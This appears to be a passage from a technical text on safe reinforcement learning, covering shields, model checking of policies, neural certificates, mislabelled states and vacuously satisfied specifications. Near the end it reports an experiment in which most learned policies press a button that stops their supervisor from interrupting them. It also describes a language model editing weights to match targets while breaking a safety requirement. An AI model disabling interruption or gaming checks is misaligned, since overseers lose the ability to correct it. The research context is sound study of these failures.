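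The choice of reward still determines whether longer training moves the policy closer to satisfying the specification or further from it. How much training is enough depends on how rare the decisive events are, which the designer has to learn from a source other than the reward.

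## Shields and checks that do not rely on the reward

A designer could argue that the guarantee need not depend on the reward. If a separate program blocks unsafe actions, or a verifier checks the finished controller, then a badly designed reward can at worst produce a controller that is useless or fails verification. Engineers use both methods, and both avoid several of the errors that break reward-based guarantees.

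### A water tank with a shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues placed a program called a shield between the learner and its environment. The shield allows an action if safety can still be enforced afterwards, and otherwise blocks or replaces it.

The construction starts from two automata. One expresses the safety specification and has a failed state, like the warehouse automaton. The other is an abstraction of the environment, a coarse model without probabilities of what can happen after each action. Alshiekh and colleagues combine them into a game. In each round, the environment picks any observation the abstraction permits, and the controller then picks an action. The controller wins if the safety automaton never reaches its failed state.

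Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out per second at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep its position for three seconds after every switch. The learner tries to save energy, but nobody knows beforehand how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

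A program solves the game by working backwards from failure. Suppose it counts in whole litres and treats a level of 100 as an overflow. If the valve has to stay open for one more second, a level of 98 is unsafe, because 2 litres may flow in while none flows out. With two more seconds, 96 is unsafe. Opening the valve at 94 could lead to 96 with two seconds to go, so the shield blocks opening above 93. It also blocks closing below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

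The remaining positions are the game's version of the viability kernel. A penalty for failure must be large enough to keep the learner within them, whereas a shield keeps the system there under any reward.

### Rewards for overruled actions

A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or correct its choice afterwards. If the shield corrects choices, the training program needs a rule for rewarding the overruled action. Suppose the learner chooses "open" at 95 litres and the shield keeps the valve closed. The program can record a penalty for "open", which teaches the learner to avoid it but does not guarantee that the final policy never will choose it. Alternatively, the program can record for "open" the reward received with the valve closed. "Open" and "closed" then look equally good at 95 litres, and the learned policy may keep choosing "open". Under either rule,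 the shield has to stay in place after training.

Q-learning still converges with a shield if the learner can observe the shield's state and the shield picks replacement actions by a fixed rule. This is because the environment and the shield then form an ordinary MDP together.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. Computing the shields for the grids and the car took at most two seconds. A deep Q-network steered the car, which never crashed with a shield but was still crashing without one at the end of training. Shielded learners were usually faster, although the shield made no difference to the score in Seaquest.

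The rule for rejected actions affected how well the robot did its task. On the larger grid, the robot had to visit two regions in order while avoiding a moving opponent. It found the best route only when it submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty for those the shield rejected. Otherwise, it settled on a worse one.

### What the shield assumes and what it leaves open

The shield's guarantee holds in every environment that behaves as the abstraction permits. Because the designer supplies the abstraction, the limit on learning safety from samples does not apply, and the shield can prevent a rare accident that the learner has never observed.

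If the abstraction is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the inlet can actually deliver 3 litres per second. The shield allows the valve to open at 93 litres, and the tank may overflow three seconds later. Any behaviour outside the abstraction also counts as a win for the controller in the game, because no shield could be designed to handle it. The shield therefore stops blocking actions for the rest of the run once the observations contradict the abstraction. An engineer can use this event as an alarm, but it may come too late.

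Even with a perfect abstraction, a shield of this kind enforces only safety requirements, whose violations happen at a definite moment. In the warehouse, a shield that accounts for the slide blocks the short way. The obvious reward machine then leads the agent to take the long way even at a discount factor of 0.9, so here the shield makes up for an unfaithful reward.

Suppose the robot can also wait in the hall. Waiting never takes it into the lane, and one more step of waiting never rules out a later visit to the station. The shield therefore never intervenes, and only the reward can make the robot drive. If the one-time gamble can leave the robot stuck behind a closed door, a shield against forbidden places permits the gamble, and a reward that counts accepting transitions still favours it. A designer who knows about the door could also block that dead end, but getting the robot to keep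 returning to the station would still depend on the reward.

### When some risk is unavoidable

A classical shield blocks every action that could make failure unavoidable, however unlikely that is. On a public road, such a shield would keep the car parked, just as an excessive crash penalty would.

Some shields therefore tolerate limited risk. A common design, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available and blocks it if it raises the probability of failure by more than a fixed factor. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that this does not bound the total risk. In their example, an agent can take two optional risks, each with a 10% chance of failure, and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. If the permitted total is 20%, the agent can safely take one optional risk, for a total of 19%, but not both, which would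 bring the total to 27.1%. A δ-shield that tolerates a doubling allows both, because each one on its own raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. To allow either risk but not both, a shield has to remember whether the agent has already taken the first.

Even a shield with memory cannot always be both safe and fully permissive, meaning that it permits every acceptable policy. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where no shield meets both conditions. Suppose the limit is 50%, and chance sends a robot left or right with equal probability. Each side offers a harmless action and one that is certain to fail. A policy that takes the fatal action on only one side fails half the time, which is acceptable. A fully permissive shield must therefore permit the fatal action on both sides, but then it also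 permits a policy that always fails. The shield cannot rule out that policy, because it observes only the side where the robot is and has no information about what the policy would have done on the other.

An alternative shield starts by permitting only the safest actions, then adds others from recorded runs as long as the worst policy it permits stays within the safety limit. Extending the shield between episodes is safe, but extending it during an episode can permit unsafe policies. Checking the limit requires the transition probabilities, which a classical shield does not need.

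### Model checking the finished policy

An engineer can also check the trained policy without intervening in training. *Mungojerrie* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that both trains and checks policies. The comparison of four reward schemes on eleven problems also used this tool. It reads a finite model and an automaton and trains a policy by sampling from them. It then fixes the policy in the model to get a Markov chain, which it passes to a model checker.

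In their example, a gambler with 5 units makes fair bets and hopes to reach 7, but quits if her wealth falls to 1 unit more than once. One good policy bets 2 units at a wealth of 5, 3 units at 3, and 1 unit at 6. If x₅, x₃ and x₆ are the chances of success from these levels, then

$$x_5=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_3,\qquad x_3=\tfrac12x_6,\qquad x_6=\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_5$$

and x₅ = 5/7, the best possible value. A model checker solves such equations for the whole chain.

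For neural policies, the tool COOL-MC builds the chain step by step from the initial state. It queries the network for an action, adds only the states that can follow, and repeats this for each new state. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) applied the tool to small networks whose weights a language model had written directly, without training. In one of six runs on a task with a safety requirement about fuel reserves, the language model edited the weights to match a list of optimal actions more closely. Agreement rose to 98.4%, but the network now violated the requirement. The model checker caught the violation, and after one round of feedback the language model wrote a network that passed.

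### Certificates for neural controllers

Many robots have continuous states, which a model checker for finite chains cannot list. Engineers can instead look for a certificate, a function on states whose local conditions together imply the guarantee. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use a function V with four properties:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
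- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- Everywhere else outside the goal, V decreases on average as the system moves.

The system then reaches the goal before any unsafe state with probability at least 1 − 1/β, which is 95% when β is 20. V starts at 1 or less and does not rise on average, so it reaches β with probability at most 1/β.

These conditions are hard to check because there are infinitely many states. *VeRecycle* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which represents the certificate as a neural network and searches for counterexamples to guide its construction. Kong and colleagues instead divide the state space into cells, compute bounds on V and its average change in each cell, and train until the bounds meet every condition. The table shows how long this took for given controllers or systems and a guarantee of 95%. Geometric Brownian motion is a simple random process that extends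 to any number of variables.

| System | State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 9,227 | 7 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

Training a controller and its certificate together took 23 hours for a model of a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables. For ten variables, Kong and colleagues obtained only a statistical result. Using a million sampled states and 94 seconds of computing, they found a function that, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, meets the conditions except in a region with at most 0.013% of the sampling probability. The bound on the success probability follows only if the conditions hold in that region too.

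Checking other certificates can be much faster. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) verifies barrier functions represented by neural networks. These functions mark out a region that a controller can keep the system inside. The method took 1.7 seconds to verify a network with two layers of 64 units and 145 seconds to verify one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. A general-purpose logic solver took more than ten minutes on the first and timed out on the second.

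Problem size is still the main limit on verification. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) write that the best solvers cannot yet handle the networks and nonlinear dynamics of autonomous vehicles and similar applications. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) warns that the computation its verifier needs grows rapidly with the number of state variables.

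The reward can sometimes supply the certificate. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for each step in a target that the system must keep visiting. If a policy is certain to keep returning, and the average time to return has an upper limit, its discounted value V rises on average until the system reaches the target. The function 1/(1 − γ) − V therefore falls on average, which an engineer can check state by state.

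Under "always long" in the warehouse at γ = 0.9, this function falls as required, from 7.0 in the hall to 6.7 in the corridor and 6.3 at the station. Under "always short", a slide leads to the automaton's failed state, where V is 0 and the function stays at 10 forever, so the check fails. The same kind of reward that ranks the wrong route higher can therefore be used to prove the right route correct, because the certificate applies to a given policy whether or not that policy is optimal.

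Abate and colleagues tested the certificates on a grid of 400 cells with eight specifications. The certificates were valid for every policy that satisfied its specification and invalid for every policy that did not, and the model checker PRISM confirmed the results. But they computed the values exactly from known probabilities, and they knew of no method that learns certificates from data for omega-regular objectives in general.

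### A wrong label

Shields, model checkers and certificates all depend on the labels being correct. In the gambler's model, the engineer writes by hand that "rich" means a wealth of 7. If she types 6 instead, the learner finds a policy that reaches 6 with probability 5/6, or 83%, and the model checker confirms that figure. But no policy reaches 7 with probability higher than 5/7, or 71%. The error is in the label, not in the formula or the checker's arithmetic.

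A faulty sensor can also make labels wrong. If the gauge in the water tank reads 5 litres too low, it shows 90 when the tank holds 95. The shield then lets the valve open, and the tank can overflow three seconds later while the gauge shows 96. The log contains no violation either.

A learner can make such errors worse by seeking them out. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* tested a method that updates its belief about having found gold after each dig, treating the detector's errors as independent. Agents usually ended up digging in the same square repeatedly. If the detector gives an empty square a 30% chance of holding gold, ten digs there raise the belief to 97% under this assumption.

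Some researchers model the uncertainty explicitly. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022), an agent keeps a belief about which cells contain coffee, an office or an obstacle. In separate work, Parac and colleagues give each label a probability based on the sensor's error rates, and assume that errors in different labels are independent given the sensor readings.

### A clause that never applies

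A formula can also hold for a reason that the designer did not have in mind. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, illustrates this on a frozen lake with the specification

$$F\,\text{goal}\;\wedge\;G\,\neg\text{hole}\;\wedge\;G(\text{act}\rightarrow F\,\text{reset})$$

The last clause requires a reset after every activation. Two paths reach the goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One crosses the activation square and later resets. The other avoids that square, so the clause holds vacuously, because no activation ever occurs. Both paths satisfy the formula with probability one and earn the same task reward.

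Bacchiani's test replaces "reset" with an impossible condition, which turns the last clause into "never activate". The path that avoids the square still satisfies the changed formula, so the reset requirement did not affect whether the path passed. The designer may want the robot to avoid the square, but passing the check is no evidence that the deployed robot will reset if it is ever pushed onto it.

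In 50 training runs with a reward only for satisfying the formula, 44 policies were more vacuous than comparable ones. In a taxi task, every learned policy avoided the condition that would have required a maintenance visit. A faulty label can also cause vacuous satisfaction, because a clause is always true if the sensor never reports its trigger.

Bacchiani proves that removing a clause from a formula, retraining and comparing the policies can mislead about whether the clause influenced training. A policy certain to satisfy the full formula is also optimal for the weaker one, so any difference between the two training runs may be accidental. Of 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications, only 631 passed a basic screen for whether such an experiment made sense.

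### After a failed check

When the formula and labels are right, a failed check can reveal a bad reward, but the engineer still needs a better controller. Gross's program gives the result as feedback to a language model, which has to write the new weights. If no network passes within a set number of rounds, the program returns the best one with its failing result.

In one of Bacchiani's grid experiments, a robot can press a button that stops its supervisor from interrupting it. The task reward favours pressing the button, and 47 of 50 learned policies did so, leaving them with zero probability of satisfying the formula. When the reward depended on satisfying the formula, all 50 policies did not press the button and reached the highest possible satisfaction probability, 0.5.

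The other failures occurred in the two grid worlds of Alshiekh and colleagues, with a reward that was already faithful, given only for satisfying the formula. Q-learning found no satisfying policy in any of 28 runs on one grid or 11 on the other, even when Bacchiani extended training to two million episodes. With potential-based shaping, which leaves the set of best policies unchanged, all 39 runs succeeded. A model checker would have rejected the failed policies in both experiments, but changing the reward produced the policies that passed.
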